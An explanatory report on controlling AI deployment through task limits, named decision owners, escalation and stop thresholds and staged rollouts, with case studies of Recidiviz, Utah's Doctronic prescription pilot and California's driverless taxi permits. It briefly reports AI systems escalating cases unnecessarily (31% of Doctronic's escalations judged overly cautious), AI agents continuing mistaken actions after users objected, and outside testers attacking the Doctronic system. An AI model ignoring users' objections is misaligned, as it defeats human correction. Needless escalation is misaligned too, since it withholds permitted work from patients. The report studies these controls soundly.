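# Task limits, named decision owners and staged rollout as controls on AI deployment

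## What each control does and how they fit together

An organisation deploys an AI system when it starts using it on real cases, such as patients, passengers, bank customers or computer files. Testers have usually tried the system beforehand, but their results hold only for the kinds of case they tried. Four controls help keep the system to those kinds of case until there is evidence that it will work on others. These controls are a written limit on its tasks, a named person who decides how far its use may go, thresholds that bring in a person or halt the system, and a rollout in stages. Hospitals, transport regulators, cloud providers, AI laboratories, banks and government agencies all use some version of them.

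An online shop, invented for this example, receives 10,000 refund requests a day and wants an AI system to answer them. Its *task limit* states in writing what the system may do, for whom and under what conditions, and excludes everything else. The system may approve or refuse refunds of up to £50, on unopened goods, for customers in Britain who bought them in the last 30 days. A £60 request falls outside the limit, and so does a question about a late parcel, even if the system would answer it well. *Grow as you learn*, from New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, advises regulators to begin with narrow problems of this sort, where staff can easily check the output and a mistake is unlikely to do harm.

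The *decision owner* is the named person or office with authority to start, widen, pause or end the deployment. In the shop's case, this is the head of customer service. An *escalation threshold* is a condition that sends a single case from the AI system to a person. For example, a request goes to staff if it mentions an injury or if the system's confidence score is below 0.9. A *stop threshold* is a condition on the system's overall record that pauses or reverses its deployment, such as an error rate above 1% in a weekly audit.

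The rollout has four stages. In *offline evaluation*, the shop runs the system on 5,000 requests that staff have already settled, without affecting any customer. In *silent mode*, also called shadow mode, the system runs on today's requests while staff answer them as before, and the shop records the system's answers without acting on them. In a *supervised pilot*, the system handles a small share of requests, and an employee approves each answer before it takes effect. In *bounded production*, the system answers without that approval, within the task limit and with monitoring. A *gate* is the decision to let the system move to the next stage, together with the evidence required for that decision. *Dwell time* is how long a release stays at one stage before the shop widens it, and *rollback* is a return to the previous version or stage.

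Each control depends on the others. Without a task limit, nobody can say which past requests belong in the test. Without a decision owner, a breach of the stop threshold triggers an alert that nobody has a duty to act on. Without a staged rollout, the alert arrives when every customer is already exposed.

### Three pairs that are easy to confuse

The £50 limit is written in a document. The *technical permission* is what the system can do with the access the shop gives it. If the payment account accepts refunds of up to £5,000, the system can pay out £5,000, and it may exceed the £50 limit even if it has been told about it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out sequences of actions for a user. Among agents working with relatively little autonomy, it counts 42 failures of intervention. In 25 of them, the agent continued or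 escalated its mistaken actions after receiving the user's objection. A £50 cap in the payment software works whether or not the system follows instructions.

People also confuse the decision owner with the *reviewer*, who checks individual outputs and may have no authority over the deployment. In the pilot, an employee approving refunds may correct the same mistake forty times in a morning but have no power to stop the system. The head of customer service has that power but may never read a refund request, so the shop needs a way for the employee to report problems to the head of customer service. It is hard to say how common such reporting is in real organisations. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on medical AI in use, found many studies calling for clear ownership and reporting structures, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor and retire their models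 in practice.

An escalation threshold can work as designed while the system as a whole goes wrong. Suppose a supplier changes the date format on its receipts and the system starts refusing valid requests. Because it does so with high confidence, no single case escalates. The fault appears only in the overall record, as a rise in refusals that staff later overturn. A stop threshold applies to that overall record.

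Choosing the escalation threshold is itself a statistical problem. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies a workflow in which one AI component proposes an answer and another scores it, with several attempts allowed. In their method, experts judge the pilot answers that each candidate threshold would have released. The method approves only the thresholds whose error rate is demonstrably below the organisation's tolerance, then picks the one that automates the most work. On questions about financial reports, with a tolerance of 5%, the share of tasks the AI could finish alone rose from 2.50% to 24.17% as expert judgments accumulated, and about 1.20% of the released answers were wrong. Rules of thumb that released an answer after consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% tolerance or automated at most 1.30% of tasks. Cho and Sun also show that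 a stricter threshold does not always lower the error rate among released answers, because moving the threshold can change which answer is released, so the shop cannot assume that raising its threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 makes it safer.

### What each stage can reveal

Offline evaluation is cheap, and the shop can repeat it on the same 5,000 requests after every change. It can only show errors on the kinds of case that somebody thought to store, which is a serious restriction for agents that choose their own steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all of these agents' possible action sequences and failures in advance, and that thoroughly testing multi-step behaviour costs more than most deployers can afford.

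Silent mode adds a test on live cases, in the form in which they arrive. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at a children's hospital in Toronto that read ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicted which were obstructed and would need surgery. On stored images it scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of cases and 0.5 is no better than chance. From August to December 2020 a separate research team recorded its predictions on 523 kidneys while the clinicians, who did not see them, treated the children as usual. The score fell to 0.50, and the model labelled every kidney obstructed. The new patients were younger and the balance of left and right kidneys had shifted, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The drop was mainly due to the image file format. The stored images were JPEGs and the live ones were PNGs, and when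 the team saved the new images as JPEGs the score rose to about 0.85. No child's treatment had depended on the predictions, and this separation from care also makes permission easier to get. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports an NHS evaluation that hospital governance teams could approve as a service evaluation because the software ran silently and left existing workflows unchanged.

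Silent mode cannot show how people behave once they see the output. *TRIAGE*, a review of medical AI, points out that an accurate system can still do harm through alert fatigue, extra workload or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. A supervised pilot is the first stage where these problems can appear. The shop may learn that staff who approve 400 refunds an hour stop reading them, or that customers reword a refused request and send it again.

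In the pilot, though, staff correct mistakes before they reach anyone, so the shop learns how often the system is wrong but very little about the consequences of an uncorrected mistake or whether a customer would notice it. Bounded production provides that information. It also covers far more cases, so rare faults start to appear. People also have a reason to probe the system, and if mentioning an allergy always produces an instant refund, some customers will find out.

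### Recidiviz's rollout process

Recidiviz, a nonprofit that makes software for prison, probation and parole agencies, has published its own version of these stages. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes the rollout of a tool that transcribes and organises meetings between officers and the people they supervise.

| Phase | Officers testing it | Human review by Recidiviz | Weekly cap |
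|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised | 1–2, with Recidiviz staff present | Every output, within two business days | 20 meetings |
| 2. Limited unsupervised | Up to 5 | Every output, with automated checks alongside | 50 meetings |
| 3. Capped unsupervised | Up to 10, full caseload | 10%, including every flagged output | 200 meetings |
| 4. General availability | Up to 20 | A statistically meaningful sample, plus automated checks on everything | None |

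Reviewers rate outputs as BAD, PARTIAL or GOOD based on the consequences of any errors. A BAD output has an error that could lead to the wrong official response, such as a note recording drug use when the person denied it. A PARTIAL output has significant inaccuracies without that risk, such as an action item assigned to the wrong person. A GOOD output may have small distortions of the kind a human notetaker would make. The BAD and PARTIAL rates must both meet a threshold before the tool advances, and the threshold tightens with each phase. A sustained spike in errors acts as a stop threshold and rolls the tool back a phase.

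Phase 1 resembles a supervised pilot but is looser than the definition above requires. Evaluators have two business days to read each output, so an officer could act on a faulty note before anyone at Recidiviz sees it. Inagaki writes that advancing "isn't a judgment call" but gives no figures for the thresholds. The account describes the reviewers in detail but does not name a decision owner with authority to advance or halt the tool.

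### The arithmetic of a gate

If a gate requires n cases in a row without a failure, a system that passes has a 95% upper bound on its failure rate of about 3/n. Suppose the system fails on a proportion p of cases, and that the cases are independent, meaning that a failure on one doesn't change the chance of a failure on another. The chance of n cases in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an answer close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

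A pilot of 300 clean refunds rules out only failure rates above about 1%. At 10,000 requests a day, the system could still make up to about 100 wrong decisions daily. A single failure among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. Ruling out lower failure rates requires much larger samples. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 2,995 clean cases to exclude a rate of 0.1% at the same confidence, and 29,956 to exclude 0.01%.

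Recidiviz's caps show how long this takes. Reviewing 300 meetings takes 15 weeks at 20 meetings a week and six weeks at 50. In phase 3, the tool handles up to 200 meetings a week, but people read only a tenth of the outputs, about 20, so reviewing 300 again takes 15 weeks.

The calculation also assumes one system and one test. If the shop tries 20 settings that each fail on 1% of requests, each setting has about a 5% chance of handling 300 requests without a failure, and the chance that at least one does so is nearly two in three. Cho and Sun allow for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more candidates.

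Independence is often the weakest assumption. If the 300 requests concern only ten products, with 30 requests each, a fault that affects one request will probably affect others for the same product. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. If m is 30 and ρ is a modest 0.1, the 300 cases provide about as much information as 77 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 4%.

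Unrepresentative test cases do more damage, and a larger sample does not fix the problem. If failures concentrate in a kind of request that is rare in the test but common in use, a test of almost any size can miss them. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 ordinary user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Vets face the same problem when a country wants to declare its cattle free of a disease because no animal has tested positive. In a review of methods for supporting such claims, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) note that the basic calculation assumes that the test is perfect and that every animal is equally likely to be infected and equally likely to be sampled. None of these assumptions usually holds. Vets can respond by testing the riskiest groups more heavily,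 and the shop could do the same for new suppliers and requests just under £50.

If reviewers catch only a fraction s of failures, the bound becomes 3/(n × s). In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted, and only 29% of the smallest ones. At a 44% catch rate, finding no failures in 300 cases rules out only failure rates above 2.3%. Wrong AI suggestions can also make reviewers less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions from a simulated AI system. Among very experienced readers, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong. Better displays may not help much. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors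 faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a less discouraging result. In its trial, cardiologists working with an AI system usually spotted the findings it had invented, and they reported clinically significant inventions in 6.5% of its responses. The cardiologists counted these themselves, so the figure excludes any they missed. The shop's best course is to measure s directly by planting known errors among its refunds.

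Finally, the system may change between stages. If the supplier updates the underlying model after the pilot, the 300 clean cases came from a system the shop no longer runs. Cho and Sun's guarantee holds only while both AI components stay fixed from calibration through deployment, and Inagaki says Recidiviz keeps evaluating after launch because models change unpredictably. The Australian government's *Statement 35* requires agencies to phase their rollouts, and its usual checks include understanding automatic model updates and the options for disabling them. A shop that cannot freeze the model version should restart its count after each update.

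### Dwell time and detection time

A clean record at one stage is weak evidence that the system works if faults have not yet had time to surface. Suppose the refund system sends some payments to expired cards, and customers begin to complain ten days after the first faulty refund. The shop runs the system on 1% of requests for two days, on 10% for two more, and then on all of them. By the end of day ten it has handled 200 requests at the 1% stage, 2,000 at the 10% stage and 60,000 at full volume, or 62,200 in all. Had the shop stayed at 1% for two weeks, the complaints would have arrived after 1,000 requests. If the fault affects one request in 50, the faster rollout leaves 1,244 customers without their money, compared with 20 under the slower one.

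Dwell time also has to be long enough for the fault to occur. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 3,000 requests. At 100 requests a day that takes 30 days, and the complaint takes ten more. A shop that will not hold a release at 1% for forty days has to look for the fault sooner, for instance by checking each day whether the bank has accepted the payments. Rollback stops the fault from spreading but does not help customers it has already affected.

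### Evidence that a control works

Compliance records, such as logs, sign-offs and dated approvals, can prove that people carried out a step, but not that the step changed anything. The experts in *EduPanel* often recognised a bad AI rating but rarely revised their own, and a log of completed reviews would look the same whether they revised it or not.

A before-and-after comparison can show that errors fell when a control was introduced, but the control may not have caused the fall if something else changed too. If the shop introduces an escalation threshold in January, refund errors may drop because the Christmas rush is over. The comparison is much stronger when everything else stays the same. When Kwong and colleagues converted their image files, the 523 kidneys and the training data stayed the same, and the score for the image-only version of the model rose from 0.50 to 0.84.

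Controlled trials assign a control at random, which helps separate its effect from that of anything else happening at the time, such as Christmas. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. As a safeguard, one group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. That group scored significantly higher on diagnostic reasoning. Random assignment supports the claim that the warnings caused the improvement, but the trial does not establish that they would work as well on a crowded ward, or in the sixth month, when physicians have grown used to them.

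An incident investigation works backwards from one failure through the controls that should have caught it. One case is enough to show that a control can fail, and often how. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* recounts how the agent of Lovable, a service that builds applications with AI, wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so that it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. No check before publication caught the flaw, and more than 170 applications went out with it. One of them exposed 18,697 user records. An investigation cannot supply a failure rate, because hardly anyone investigates the faults that a control did stop.

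## Utah's agreement for AI prescription renewals

On 23 and 24 October 2025, Utah and Doctronic signed an agreement that allows an AI system to renew prescriptions for Utah residents. Doctronic runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with physicians. The state's signatories were the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024 to study AI and run supervised trials of it, and the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses physicians. Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so the Division promised not to enforce certain rules for 12 months, as long as Doctronic kept to the agreement. Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that the US Food and Drug Administration had signalled it did not plan to intervene. The service opened in December, according to Deseret News (2026), and the state announced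 it on 6 January 2026. A renewal costs the patient $4.

The published text, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), is signed, although its heading still includes the word "draft". It sets out the limits on the task in detail, but its rules for reducing supervision are much vaguer, and most of the later trouble concerned those rules.

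### What the system may renew

The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed clinician has already written it. It may not start a drug or change a dose. The drug must be on a list of 192 attached to the agreement. The list excludes controlled substances, which are drugs legally classified as having a risk of abuse, such as opioids. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician. The agreement doesn't specify that number and instead refers to the accepted standard of care for each drug.

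Software enforces part of the agreement. Patients prove their identity through an outside company and photograph their pill bottle or an old label. The system matches the name, reads the dose and checks for more recent information in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, so a patient can't obtain a drug simply by claiming to take it. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and overdue laboratory tests. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months after launch, disclosed that outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities in deliberate attacks on the system. Officials judged that the safeguards substantially limited harm to typical users and that hard stops prevented the system from dispensing controlled substances. These judgments are somewhat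 reassuring, but the one about typical users doesn't cover people who try to trick the system.

The drug list is broad. It includes melatonin and vitamin E, as well as apixaban and rivaroxaban, blood thinners that can cause fatal bleeding, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, states that the list left out drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. It also proposes that patients on several blood thinners should have current laboratory results on file, and that patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, should have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. All of those drugs were on the list, so it was wider than the Office described. The Office has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache pills, leaving 190 drugs.

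### How a case reaches a physician

Under the agreement, the system, the patient or a pharmacist can escalate a case. The system must refer a case when its complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", when information conflicts, or when the patient may be suffering a complication from the drug. The agreement does not specify those thresholds, but it does require a case to go to a clinician licensed in Utah if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. Patients may ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists, who see a label identifying each AI-generated renewal, may refer any of them to a Doctronic physician.

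These routes catch different mistakes. The automatic route depends on the system detecting a problem. A patient whose kidneys are failing without symptoms has no reason to ask for a physician. The pharmacist may spot a dangerous combination of drugs but usually can't see blood test results. The pharmacist's route leads to a physician at Doctronic who may never have met the patient. The clinician who wrote the original prescription has no formal part in the process.

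### Who may change or end the agreement

Zach Boyd, the Office's director, is the decision owner for changes to the task limits and review phases. Boyd may amend Doctronic's proposal, the part of the agreement that contains them, but must consult the Division first and make the amendment in writing. Either the Office or Doctronic may end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

The agreement names no event that pauses the system. Doctronic must send monthly reports with its counts of accepted and denied requests and its rates of agreement with physicians. It must also report complaints and any adverse health outcomes it becomes aware of, but the agreement sets no deadline for this. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the Office may ask for a plan to fix the problem, and an inadequate plan nullifies the agreement. This process requires someone at the Office to notice the problem and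 decide to act. Doctronic itself may not know about a problem, since a patient harmed by a 90-day supply may go to a hospital weeks later, where the staff have never heard of the company.

Every renewal also carries a licensed physician's name. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes this physician as an accountable practitioner and states that licensing standards for such professionals are "untouched". But in the Doctronic agreement, the Division promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider who relies on the system solely as the named prescriber and does not deal directly with the patient. This protects physicians from blame for decisions they had little power over, but it also makes the name on the prescription a weaker guarantee than patients might suppose. Patients keep their right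 to sue.

### The phases as signed and as amended

| Phase | Cases in the signed agreement | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, after the event |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, with quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review |

Phase 1 is a supervised pilot, and phases 2 and 3 are bounded production with different amounts of checking. The agreement includes no silent mode. As offline evidence, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which its system's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's chief executive and a co-founder co-wrote the study, which tested diagnosis and treatment of new complaints. Deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure pill is a different task.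 The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also does some testing before it signs such agreements. Under its *Regulatory Relief Process*, applicants supply a demonstration version for staff to attack. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that an analysis in the journal *JAMA Health Forum* criticised the limited evidence before deployment.

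Published accounts disagree about the phases. The law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, describes physician review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by random sampling of about 10%. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the same 250 for each group of medicines, but then has 1,000 reviewed afterwards. The difference comes largely from an amendment. According to the Office's FAQ, the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, and now each medication group advances separately after its own 250. The Office must approve the move from phase 1 to phase 2. The FAQ lists no change to the later phases, so the full review of the next 1,000 cases and the monthly 5–10% sample appear to remain in force. Dinsmore's version leaves out phase 2. It is unclear whether the 1,000 cases also apply to each group separately.

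The requirement for approval matters because the signed text assigns one kind of review to the first 250 patients and another to the next 1,000, without making the change conditional on a result. The text lists benchmarks for each phase but sets no pass mark for any of them. The phase 1 benchmarks are the share of eligible requests that the AI approves, the share of its decisions with which physicians agree, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy successfully. Phase 2 adds the rates at which patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase 3 adds patient satisfaction and speed.

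Without a numerical threshold, the Office has to decide how much agreement is enough and what counts as agreement, such as whether a physician who asks for one more blood pressure reading is disagreeing with the AI. It also has to decide whether a high approval rate is a good sign, since a careless system would approve more requests than a careful one, and how to weigh one dangerous disagreement against twenty trivial ones. There is a reasonable case for leaving the threshold open in the first agreement of its kind, when nobody had data to base a number on. But this lets the company and its regulator settle on a standard after seeing the results, and both have an interest in the pilot succeeding.

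### What the reviews can catch

If one renewal in 1,000 is harmful, harmful renewals occur independently, and a reviewing physician recognises every one, the chance of finding at least one in the 250 cases of phase 1 is 1 − 0.999^250, or 22%. The chance rises to 71% over the 1,250 cases of phases 1 and 2 combined. Physicians would therefore have a 78% chance of finding no harmful renewals in phase 1, and finding none in 250 cases rules out only harm rates above about 1.2%.

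Those figures overstate the review's chance of finding a harmful renewal. If physicians recognise only half of the harmful renewals, the chances of finding one fall to 12% and 46%. The signed agreement also counts patients, some of whom never receive an AI renewal. In the pilot's early data, the system escalated 28% of cases, so 250 patients would yield about 180 recommended renewals and a 16% chance that at least one would be harmful.

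In phase 2, physicians find mistakes only after the prescription has gone out. If one in 1,000 renewals were harmful, about one patient in this phase would receive a harmful renewal before anyone checked it. The agreement sets no deadline for the check. State officials later said it happens soon after the prescription is issued, which could mean in time to fix the mistake with a call to the pharmacy, or after the patient has taken the drug for a week.

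Phase 3 catches much less. If Doctronic issued 1,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 was harmful, physicians reviewing a 5% sample would read 50 a month. Their chance of finding a harmful renewal would be about 5% in any month and 45% over a year, during which about 12 patients would receive one. A 10% sample would raise the yearly chance to 70%. Kaur calculated that, at this rate of harm, physicians would need to read 2,995 cases for a 95% chance. With a 5% sample, they would reach that number only after Doctronic had issued nearly 60,000 renewals, about 60 of them harmful.

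The actual volume has been far lower. The AI completed fewer than 600 renewals from January through September 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic, which cites data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published. That is under 67 a month, so a 5% sample would be about three renewals a month. A year of sampling at that rate would have roughly a 4% chance of including a harmful renewal. At this scale Doctronic could keep reviewing every renewal, and there is little to gain from stopping.

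The change to counting by medication group makes phase 1 a much better test of risky drugs. Suppose that blood thinners account for 4% of requests and that one in 100 of those renewals is harmful. Under the original rule, the first 250 patients would include about ten on blood thinners, with a 10% chance of at least one harmful renewal among them. The system could then have renewed blood thinners without prior approval, based on a record almost entirely from other drugs. With 250 blood thinner renewals, the chance of at least one harmful renewal is 92%. However, a group with few requests may take years to reach 250. If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, the whole list needs 2,250 approved renewals to leave phase 1.

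### The first results

In the first five months of data released by the state, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, TechTarget reported. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the physician did not approve a renewal and asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

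Out of every 100 cases, the AI recommended renewal in 72. The first physician accepted about 65 or 66 of these recommendations and queried the other six or seven. The second physician agreed with the AI on about four of those, leaving two that neither physician accepted. Fierce Healthcare cautions that the sample was small. If it contained 250 recommendations, the 95% confidence interval around the 97% figure would run from roughly 94% to 99%.

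The second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first disagreed with the AI, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If the second physician had also reviewed the renewals the first accepted and objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 86% of the AI's recommendations. The same system could therefore score 86%, 91% or 97%, depending on whether the rule requires approval from both physicians, the first one or either one.

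A second opinion is useful because physicians differ, and one who asks for another blood test may be more cautious than most. It is therefore fairer to compare how often the AI disagrees with physicians with how often physicians disagree with one another. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah for its Medical Licensing Board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Establishing this properly requires two physicians to read the same sample of cases independently, including those the first physician would have passed.

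Agreement is also limited here because the physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a pregnancy, or the patient did not mention one, two physicians could both approve the same bad renewal. To check the history, someone would have to talk to the patient or open the medical record.

The reviewers also work with or for Doctronic, whose business depends on reaching the later phases. This could influence even honest reviewers, as could seeing the AI's recommendation before making their own decision. Doctronic reports the agreement rate, benefits from a high one, and supplied the severity ratings for the disagreements, which ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" on a previously published scale. Having outside physicians assess a sample of patients without seeing the AI's answer would provide much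 stronger evidence. So would planting errors, such as an invented patient with a known drug interaction.

Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) quotes the state's review of the escalated cases, in which physicians agreed that more information was necessary in 69% and judged the other 31% overly cautious. The overly cautious escalations amount to about nine in every 100 cases overall. The state welcomed this caution in a new system but looked forward to seeing less of it. Reducing it means changing the system, so the phase 1 count would have to start again.

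The figures through September are harder to reconcile with these. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests, or about a quarter, whereas 72% would be 1,668. The percentages must have different denominators, perhaps because many requests ended at the identity check or concerned drugs outside the list. Most people who asked for a renewal did not get one from the AI, and the 97% figure does not cover them.

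### The Medical Board's demand

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), a panel of physicians and physician assistants, called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that a refill is more than routine paperwork because each one is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and ask whether the drug still works. Patients who skip this review, they wrote, may stay on outdated treatment for years.

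The state refused the Board's request the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the directors of the Division and the Office pointed out that the pilot was still in phase 1, with a physician approving every renewal. They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and prompted many changes. They also noted that 11 of the Board's 14 members had signed the letter, that such letters should come from public meetings, and that the Board's role was advisory. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it was taking part in the process as designed (*Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*).

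The state had the better argument about immediate danger, because suspending a pilot in which physicians approve everything would have removed little risk. But that argument no longer applies once a medication group enters phase 2, and it doesn't address the Board's complaint about reassessment, because the approving physician relies on the AI's interview. Others shared the Board's unease. Days earlier, the physician Eric Bressman had called the state's approach a flawed regulatory playbook in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the Board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

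Two weeks after refusing to suspend the pilot, the Office conceded much of the clinical case for suspending it. It acknowledged in its May memo that missing records matter most in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot does. A pharmacy record shows that a patient collected a drug, but not that a specialist decided last week to stop it, or that the patient has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which matters for anyone taking a common antidepressant.

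The Office nevertheless decided not to require access to medical records. It reasoned that a strict rule might exclude the people the service could help most, since by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also observed that pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew some prescriptions with little information. It preferred to have Doctronic recommend that patients either share their records or accept a free video appointment, and record why any patients declined. The argument about access is reasonable, but it depends partly on the claim that the list had already excluded the drugs for which records matter most, and the memo's proposals undermine that claim.

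Under those proposals, the system would ask about bleeding, planned procedures and interacting drugs for three blood thinners, and any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. The first supply would last 30 days, with a compulsory physician visit at about day 90. Long-term users of the steroid prednisone would see a physician at day 60 and every three months after that. The Office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It wanted the malpractice waiver deleted and the cap lifted for renewals.

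The Board had no authority to stop the pilot, which continued. Its members did help change the task limits, since, according to the memo, the drug proposals came from concerns that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised publicly. They would have had more influence before the launch.

### A year on

The 12-month term ended on 24 October 2026. The agreement allowed Doctronic to request one extension of up to a year, provided it did so at least 30 days before the term ended. The legislature has since revised the law on these agreements in the *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), and the Office now says they can be extended up to twice. On the day the term ended, the Office's FAQ still described any continuation as the Office's decision. Nonalgorithmic wrote on 19 November as though the service remained open, which suggests but does not confirm that the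 Office extended the agreement.

Most of the drug list was probably still in phase 1 that autumn. Fewer than 600 renewals had been completed by the end of September, so at most two medication groups could have reached 250, assuming completed renewals are the ones that count toward that threshold. A group that reached it would still have needed the Office's approval. According to the state's slides, the independent review had begun, as had checks on the data Doctronic reports. The October FAQ doesn't include any findings from the review.

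Utah's later agreements are stricter in several respects. Legion Health, a psychiatric care company, may renew maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety. Care pathway pilots go further by letting an AI system assess patients and recommend treatment for a narrow set of conditions. Nolla Health's system, for example, may treat mild acne with creams and gels.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Care pathway pilots |
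|---|---|---|---|
| Review before issue | 250 renewals per medication group | 250 requests | Every prescription, by two physicians |
| Pass mark for less review | None in the agreement | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% across the next 1,000 | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
| Later sampling | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

To pass, Legion's system can disagree with physicians in at most four of its first 250 cases and nine of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's comparison with Doctronic. Doctronic's early agreement rate of 91% would mean about 22 disagreements in 250 cases, and even the 97% rate would mean seven or eight, so neither would have passed. The limits are still crude, because a system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass the first stage about 13% of the time, and a missed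 sign of suicidal thinking counts the same as a quibble over dates. Legion's agreement handles the most serious cases separately by sending patients with suicidality, mania, pregnancy or a severe side effect straight to a human clinician.

The care pathway pilots set a lower agreement threshold for a riskier task, but two independent physicians must both approve each prescription, whereas a renewal counts as sound if either reviewer accepts it. Unlike Doctronic's agreement, the pilots also specify when the service must stop. A severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach must be reported within 24 hours, and it pauses the autonomous service and returns every case to human review.

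In October 2026 the state approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Two of Utah's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the wider programme (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). By that month the Office's FAQ also covered August AI, which renews prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which assesses patients and delivers physical therapy exercises. Utah was therefore allowing AI systems to recommend new treatment within a year of signing an agreement that barred any new prescription. Outside evaluators will now vet new proposals, and the state has asked the Medical Board to help assess about 40 of them.

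## California's permits for driverless taxis

California applies the same permit rules to every company that wants to run driverless cars, whereas Utah negotiates its limits with one company at a time. California legalised testing in 2012, and its Department of Motor Vehicles has allowed cars with nobody at the wheel since April 2018. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, lost its driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, provides more than a million rides a month in the state. It was the only company with a permit for public driverless service in June 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

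### The operational design domain

A driverless car's task limit is its *operational design domain*. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as the conditions the company designed the driving system to operate in, including the kind of road, the weather and the time of day. In September 2021, for example, the DMV allowed Cruise to run its cars on certain San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, in nothing worse than light rain and light fog.

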